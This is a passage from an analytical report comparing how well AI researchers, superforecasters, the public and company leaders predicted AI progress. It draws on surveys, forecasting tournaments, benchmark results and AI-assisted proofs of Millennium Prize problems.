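| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | After 2033 | Proofs reached, devising the theorems unclear |
| Install the electrical wiring in a house | After 2033 | Not reached |

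The two entries marked "probably" are judgements. AI systems had outscored a human reference solution on a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small model, and METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests they can build a website of this kind. The Millennium Prize forecast was the clearest miss, since AI solved one of these problems at least seven years before the date by which respondents gave it an even chance of doing so.

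Survey respondents also gave future dates for some tasks that AI could already do, such as an even chance of AI writing simple Python code. Grace and colleagues had repeated every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. They compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the dates had moved later for 15. Each respondent answered questions about only four randomly chosen tasks, so a specialist in computer vision might have had to guess about poker. If many respondents didn't know what AI could already do, a late date may reflect out-of-date knowledge rather than a considered view of the future.

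### The Millennium Prize

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 LEAP experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The median superforecaster also gave about 20% for 2030.

AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous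 problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

Other forecasters had expected a longer wait. In November 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, though only 21 people had answered the second question. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

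Many of the LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the company and a team of mathematicians might be a year to a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. Sceptics dismissed such statements as corporate talk, and one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A rival company solved Navier-Stokes twenty months after DeepMind's statement.

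Many panelists who gave low probabilities relied on the theory that language models match patterns and can't produce deep new concepts, so AI would need an entirely different design. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. The difference is real, but many drew the wrong conclusion about language models from it. Armstrong and colleagues had also used the Riemann hypothesis in 2014 as their example of a goal that needs insight and so has no predictable date.

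The timing depended on rivalry as well as ability. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges* that OpenAI took up Navier-Stokes only after hearing rumours that Anthropic was about to solve it, and finished in about a week with as many as 10,000 agents working at once. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Alpöge for most of a year, described slow progress until mid-August and rapid progress afterwards, with the help of several AI models. A forecaster who judged AI's mathematical ability perfectly could still have got the date wrong by months, because nobody outside the companies knew when one of them would make a serious attempt.

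This evidence cannot show whether the LEAP experts were well calibrated, because some events that calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance do happen. The two proofs are also not independent tests, since both came from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics. They drew attention because they succeeded, while LEAP's other questions about distant dates are still open.

The proofs help in comparing forecasters. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so a solution by then favours the first group's forecasts by at least five to one. The forecast of 60% by 2040 deserves little credit, because the question could only resolve this early if the answer was yes. The proofs also add to the evidence that different groups of forecasters made the same error about mathematics. AI researchers in 2016 and 2023, LEAP's experts and Metaculus forecasters all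 expected AI to take much longer to solve problems of this kind.

LEAP's question may take years to resolve. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

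If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for the usual prize procedure, neither proof can count before late 2028. The question about 2027 would then resolve as no, and the experts' 10% would look slightly too high, even though AI had solved two problems by then. But LEAP's criteria mention reports of a solution, not a prize, so the question might resolve sooner.

### Forecasting contests from 2019 to 2023

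Earlier contests covered many more questions over shorter periods. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. The contest offered prize money, and its forecasts looked between six months and more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

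Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the range of outcomes that the forecasters had thought possible. If the forecasters had no bias, the true value should land in the top tenth of that range as often as in the bottom tenth. This was roughly the case across all 69 questions, but opposite errors on different types of question had cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

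Prieto doubts that the data show AI improving quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. One set of computing questions concerned the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress in research.

The forecasts were only a little better than chance. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and higher is better. The combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% scored zero or below. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that closed about two years before the answer was known than on those that closed less than a year before. They were also no more accurate on questions with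 more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

An earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 did better, averaging 1.77 on its numerical questions with no sign of bias. Its participants included AI safety specialists as well as leading Metaculus forecasters. Their expertise may not explain the difference, however, because only 11 numerical questions had resolved.

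Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in 2021 in which the forecasts were much further off. He paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022. Their combined forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, was about 13%, and the result was 50%. They also underestimated the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, forecasting 57% against a result of 68%.

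The other two forecasts were close. Forecasters predicted 73% accuracy at recognising actions in videos, slightly below the actual 75%, and 70% at recognising images altered to fool the system, slightly above the actual 67%. Google published the winning MATH result in the last days of June, so the forecasters would have looked considerably better if the deadline had been two weeks earlier. When Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for 2023, Metaculus did well, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again too low.

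### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, after several years of fast progress on benchmarks, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI describes the 421 participants as mostly early in their careers. Three-quarters of them thought that HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The table gives the participants' median forecasts. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

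| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
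| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the last column may not reflect this.)

About 77% of the roughly 900 ranges contained the outcome. This looks like good calibration, but the ranges concern only seven outcomes, and the share varied from 58% to 87% across them, so a different choice of questions could easily have made the same people look overconfident or too cautious.

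The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it appears. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median forecast made after it was about 10% above. The two errors happened to balance in the combined forecast.

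On Cybench, many forecasters who explained their answers did not extend the existing trend. They also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that did well on cybersecurity tests might look dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, some expected the score to rise quickly to near its maximum, as it had on earlier benchmarks, but progress slowed before it got there.

The revenue forecast was worse than any of the benchmark forecasts. Part of the fault lay with the survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which from the correct starting point gives

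6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $22 billion

The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8 times in a year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in biology. The ratings depend on the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities, and OpenAI abolished a fourth rating, for persuasion, before anyone could score the forecasts about it.

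### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She then named ten tasks for the year ahead, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of December and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her assessment on 13 August, which she made with help from two AI models.

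| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Position in August | Harder task (20%) | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
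| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with the largest gap in mathematics. The doubt about the journal paper concerned the writing, because several people who replied to her on X thought AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write it themselves. The proofs of Navier-Stokes and Riemann have since strengthened the case that the mathematics is good enough.

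Cotra's probabilities may still turn out well calibrated. She expected AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. If it manages all five easier tasks and the journal paper, it will only slightly exceed her expectation. At 80% each, all five easier tasks would succeed about a third of the time. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

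Her forecast for METR's time horizon looked close to right by November, as described earlier. Nobody can yet score her median forecast of $110 billion for the yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because the result depends on December's sales.

### Whether the errors have one direction

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too late for some tasks and too early for others, so any single correction would have improved some forecasts but worsened more of them. Levermore tested two such corrections. Making every task arrive 1.5 times sooner worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, and making every task arrive 1.5 times later worsened it to 0.26.

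The type of question explains part of the pattern. Forecasts were most often too slow for mathematics, programming and questions answered in text, and most often too fast for physical tasks and for counts of supercomputers and papers. One likely reason is that companies can train AI cheaply on work that a computer can mark. This doesn't always hold, because forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, which a computer also marks.

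Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI's effects on the world. In 2025, revenue grew much faster than either Cotra or the median AI Digest forecaster expected, while public concern about technology grew more slowly than they expected. These errors don't fit a pattern of underestimating test scores and overestimating real-world effects.

The errors also depended on who was forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. People who already expected rapid progress were more likely to overestimate it. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, and the AI 2027 team estimated that the measurable parts of its scenario moved at about 65% of the predicted pace that year.

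A forecaster can err in different directions from one year to the next. Cotra overestimated benchmark scores in 2025, but by August 2026 she thought she had underestimated AI in several areas. If she had lowered all her 2026 forecasts in response to her 2025 results, her error on mathematics would have been even larger. Correcting for one year's misses is therefore risky, especially when the correction is carried over from benchmark scores to unsolved problems in mathematics or from software to robots.

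## Specialists, trained forecasters and the public compared

The best-known comparison of experts and non-experts on AI timelines found no difference between them, but the researchers had misread a spreadsheet column. Better comparisons now exist. In the XPT, specialists forecast AI results more accurately than superforecasters did, though not results across all subjects, and both groups did far better than the public. The reasons for these differences are less clear.

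### A comparison that used the wrong column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 published predictions of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. The predictions came from a database of 257 statements about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they believed came from experts with 33 they believed did not. Of the expert predictions, 34% placed such AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the non-expert predictions. They concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable.

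Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the public dataset had no column showing who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) concluded that the researchers had instead used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date. It marked predictions where an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or a non-expert had relied on expert opinion. Experts who offered a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. The column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that this must be what had happened.

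Five well-known predictors, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The supposed non-experts included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, and the supposed experts included the journalist Brad Darrach. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but another thirty were doubtful for other reasons.

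Even with correct labels, the comparison would have been weak. The groups were so small that figures of 34% and 39% are compatible with a true gap of about 25 percentage points. Also, only 15 of the 95 dates had passed by 2012, so the study compared the dates people gave rather than their accuracy.

After Grace found the error, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

| Predictor | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
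|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but the groups' forecasts no longer look alike. People who worked specifically on human-level AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside these fields were the most sceptical. The table can't show which group was right.

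The dates still cluster after the correction. When the two mislabelled groups are combined, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and this total doesn't depend on who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that a date about 20 years away appeals to predictors because it makes their work seem relevant but is too late to embarrass them during their careers. Publication may also play a part, because a person who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to write about the date. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

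Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, gives three reasons to keep doubting expert timelines: experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that people rarely become skilled at this task. These are good reasons not to rely on an expert's date, but they don't show that a non-expert's date is just as good. The original paper also argued that experts' predictions looked like past failed ones, but this resemblance is less surprising because the 15 failed predictions were among the 95.

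In 2026, ten years after the correction appeared, Sarma and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Their broader argument, that nobody has a track record on AGI, does not depend on that finding.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In the XPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts made forecasts between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, so the two groups' accuracy can be compared.

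Four of the outcomes concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
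| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave all four outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but still below 50%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If faster progress in language models caused all four, they count for little more than a single result, which would favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. The groups differ even more, in relative terms, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, a question that resolves in 2030. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

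The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 questions together, counting experts only on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Questions about climate technology may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made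 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Specialists and trained forecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The public group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. A reader would therefore do better to combine forecasts from several experts or several superforecasters than to rely on one person from either group.

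Individual participants did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the past trend. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a weapon, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. On the AI questions, the no-change rule would have missed all four outcomes. The overall result is a good reason to start a forecast from the trend, but it doesn't show that the same rules work as well for AI milestones.

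### Four kinds of forecaster in LEAP

Most of LEAP's questions have not resolved, so the panel is better evidence of how groups differ than of which group is right. The white paper by Murphy and colleagues covers 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists). It compares them with the panel's superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the researchers weighted to match the American population.

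The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions that the institute put to all three groups in 2025 and 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
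| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public usually expected the least progress. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts in which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. One exception was the "rapid progress" scenario, where the public's answers averaged 26% and the experts' 23%, but that question asked respondents to predict the panel's votes.

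Experts and superforecasters were much closer. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in most of the others. One of the widest gaps was over self-driving cars. In these early rounds, superforecasters were more optimistic than experts only about drug discovery.

All these groups overlap heavily. Murphy and colleagues report a measure called Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, minus the chance of the reverse. Across the 68 forecasts it was 0.16. If ties are ignored, the expert gives the faster forecast in

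(1 + 0.16) / 2 = 58%

of such pairs, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. For experts and superforecasters, the figure is 55%. Knowing that somebody is an AI expert therefore tells a reader very little about what that person expects, although the medians of large groups can differ clearly.

The type of expert mattered even less. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when about 20 would be expected by chance alone. Economists' reputed skepticism about AI progress and AI company employees' reputed optimism did not show up clearly in the answers. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

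Agreement between the groups didn't prevent large errors. In late 2025 LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. The jump in ability was probably smaller than the jump in the score, but the forecast for 2030 was still much too low.

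### Eight-hour tasks and METR's latest figures

In spring 2026, LEAP asked when METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours, and how long it would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found little difference between the groups on the second question. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, which left 255 days until the end of the year. To reach 3.4 hours in that time, the horizon would have to double about every 216 days. That is close to its long-run average of 210 days but much slower than the 135 days of 2025. At the faster rate, the forecast would have been

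1.5 × 2^(255/135) = 5.6 hours

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result had already reached the public's median forecast for December.

METR's November figure of 27 hours can't be compared directly with these forecasts, because it is for 50% success rather than 80%. If the gap between the 50% and 80% figures is as wide as it was for GPT-5, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%. All three forecasts now look too low, and continuing the 2025 trend would have come closer. The conversion is rough, and METR had also changed its tasks by November.

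The groups' answers about eight-hour tasks are harder to reconcile with their answers about 2026. The table shows how quickly the horizon would have to double for both of a group's medians to be right, assuming it reaches eight hours in the middle of the predicted year.

| Group | Doubling time implied for 2026 | Year for eight hours | Doubling time implied after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 months | 2030 | Nearly 3 years |
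| Superforecasters | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 8 months | 2037 | More than 7 years |

Every group's answers imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, and the experts' answers imply a sharper one than the superforecasters'. Some of this is reasonable caution, since a forecaster who sees a risk that progress will stall should give a median date later than the trend implies. The median answers to the two questions may also come from different people. But nothing in METR's data at the time suggested a doubling time of three years, and many respondents may have answered the second question without checking that their answer was consistent with their first.

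Going from an 80% horizon of 5 hours in November 2026 to one of 8 hours takes about 0.7 doublings. That is two or three months at METR's current pace and about five at the older one, so the milestone would arrive in the first half of 2027. Even if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the milestone would arrive around the end of 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 therefore looks closest, and the public's forecast of 2037 is probably about ten years too late.

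These dates rest on few measurements of how long the tasks take people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the benchmark in use during the survey had 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than any of these groups. Murphy and colleagues collected some of their public statements:

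| Person | Date of statement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and perhaps than everyone together by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably before the end of Donald Trump's second term in January 2029 |
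| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

If the LEAP panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050. Part of the gap between LEAP's experts and company leaders comes from definitions, because LEAP's definition of AGI includes a limit on cost and the leaders set none. The experts also expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% from 2025 to the end of 2030. That is slower than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend, but very different from Amodei's warning in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. In August 2025, Musk predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

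The leaders' predictions differ more than some summaries suggest. Murphy and colleagues describe them as predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029, but Hassabis's range runs from 2030 to 2035. The statements come from interviews and social media, where bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones. Most lack a stated probability, so they can't be scored. Musk did give a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. If he is wrong, the penalty under logarithmic scoring will be almost unlimited.

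The leaders' record so far is mixed. No AI was smarter than any person at everything by the end of 2025. One LEAP panelist mocked an Anthropic forecast that AI would be doing 90% of American coding within six months, and another recalled Musk's many early promises about self-driving cars. The leaders have done better than their critics on mathematics, where AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. Murphy and colleagues contrasted Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2027 with the 20% chance experts gave that AI would solve or help to solve one of these problems by 2030.

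### Knowledge, skill and caution

If subject knowledge explains the differences, specialists should do best in their own field. In the XPT they did so on AI, but on climate technology they did worse than the superforecasters. LEAP offers another test, because computer scientists know far more than economists about how AI systems work. The two groups did not give clearly different answers, which suggests that technical knowledge did not make a large difference to their forecasts. Both groups may have had the knowledge that matters most, such as recent benchmark results, which anybody who follows AI closely will have seen.

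The gap between the public and the other two groups could also come from differences in effort. LEAP pays experts about $167 a survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. The median time spent on each survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. To separate knowledge from effort, researchers would have to pay randomly chosen members of the public as much as experts and see whether their forecasts changed.

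General forecasting skill doesn't explain why superforecasters were further off than experts on AI in 2022. They had excellent records on world politics but gave the observed AI outcomes less than half the probability that experts did. Within LEAP's public group, Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress. This is some evidence that forecasting skill doesn't lead people to a particular view of AI.

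The evidence that superforecasters are generally superior is weaker than its reputation. A popular claim is that they did 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* first described the winners as superforecasters, then changed this to the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts, so much of the advantage may have come from better aggregation. It also notes that people who volunteer for months of forecasting should beat the general public through effort alone, even if training has no effect.

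Caution about change fits the XPT results better. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, as they would if they started by assuming that things usually stay as they are. That assumption works well in world politics, where most of the dramatic events that people ask about don't happen. The no-change rule performed well in the XPT, which shows that the assumption was reasonable for most of the tournament too, but it fails when something is improving quickly.

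But superforecasters can't be cautious about AI by nature. In LEAP's first rounds, they expected AI to play a larger part in drug discovery than the experts did. By spring 2026, they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and expected AGI three years earlier. Caution may explain their forecasts in 2022, when few of them had reason to follow AI closely, but they evidently abandoned it later.

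METR (2025) tested more directly how much the two groups' disagreement depends on the AI capabilities they expect. It asked for the probability that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would start growing three times as fast. It then asked forecasters to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The groups' estimates moved closer together, with medians of 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. At least on this question, the groups seem to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. However, people may respond differently to real evidence, which they can dispute, than to evidence they are told to assume.

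### Self-selection and commercial interest

People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to make a career of it. If this explains the difference between experts and others, specialists would have given early dates before they learned anything about the subject. Armstrong's corrected table fits this explanation, because researchers who had chosen to work on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. The XPT's climate results also fit it, if people who believe in new energy technology tend to work on it. But both results would also appear if working on a technology made people enthusiastic about it.

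Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. A person's general outlook on AI may therefore shape their forecasts more than their job does. People may also have formed their outlook by watching benchmarks, and the survey can't show which came first.

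LEAP's researchers checked whether people with particular views were more willing to answer. Among the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for both differences, the main results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that unusual respondents distorted the results. The adjustment can't show whether experts hold their views because of what they know or because of the kind of person who becomes an AI expert, since everyone invited was already one.

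Researchers could separate these explanations by asking students for their AI forecasts before they choose a field and again several years later. If future AI specialists gave earlier dates than their classmates in the first survey, self-selection would account for at least that part of the gap. Any further change among those who went into AI would have to come from what they learned there or from the people around them.

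Commercial interest is the obvious explanation for the company leaders' forecasts, since they need to attract investors and staff. If it affected everyone who earns a living from AI, LEAP's industry group should have expected faster progress than the economists and policy specialists, but Murphy and colleagues found no clear sign of this. This is weak evidence about the companies that matter most, because only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP also pays people for accuracy, whereas a chief executive speaking in public has other incentives.

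Company leaders also see unreleased models and decide which problems to attack, as OpenAI did when it put thousands of agents to work on Navier-Stokes. An early date from a chief executive could therefore reflect inside information, salesmanship or both, and readers can't tell which from public statements. Asking employees of each company to forecast their rivals' results as well as their own would help distinguish these explanations. Inside information should make employees more accurate only about their own company, while general enthusiasm for AI should make them too optimistic about every company. If they were too optimistic only about their own employer, loyalty or commercial interest would be the more likely cause.

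## What can be checked before a long-range forecast comes due

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 for another two decades. Until then, researchers can look for evidence of its reliability in how forecasters have changed their answers, whether the people who did well on short-range questions agree about distant ones, and how forecasts made decades ago in other fields turned out.

### Why revisions should average zero

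Suppose that a forecaster gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and is waiting for the results of an important experiment. The forecaster thinks that good and bad results are equally likely, and would raise the forecast to 60% after good ones and lower it to 20% after bad ones. The average of these is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

which is today's forecast. If the average were 50%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 50%. A coherent forecaster's probability today therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

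A forecast can make a single large jump and still pass this test. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough this year that would raise the forecast to 85%, and that the forecast would otherwise fall to 35%. The probability-weighted average is again 40%, so a 45-point jump after a breakthrough would not be a forecasting error.

A long run of revisions in one direction is harder to justify. If upward and downward revisions are the same size, they should be equally common, and eight upward revisions in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance. But if the forecaster was allowing for a rare, large revision in the opposite direction, a run of small revisions is normal. In the breakthrough example, five years in a row without a breakthrough would have a 59% chance if the chance of a breakthrough stayed the same each year.

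A forecaster's median date can move later every year even if their forecasts are coherent. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Someone who gives it a 2.7% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median 25 years away until it arrives. Their forecast also implies a 25% chance that it won't arrive within 50 years, so 50 years of receding dates would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The probability of arrival by a fixed year is a better test of coherence than the median date.

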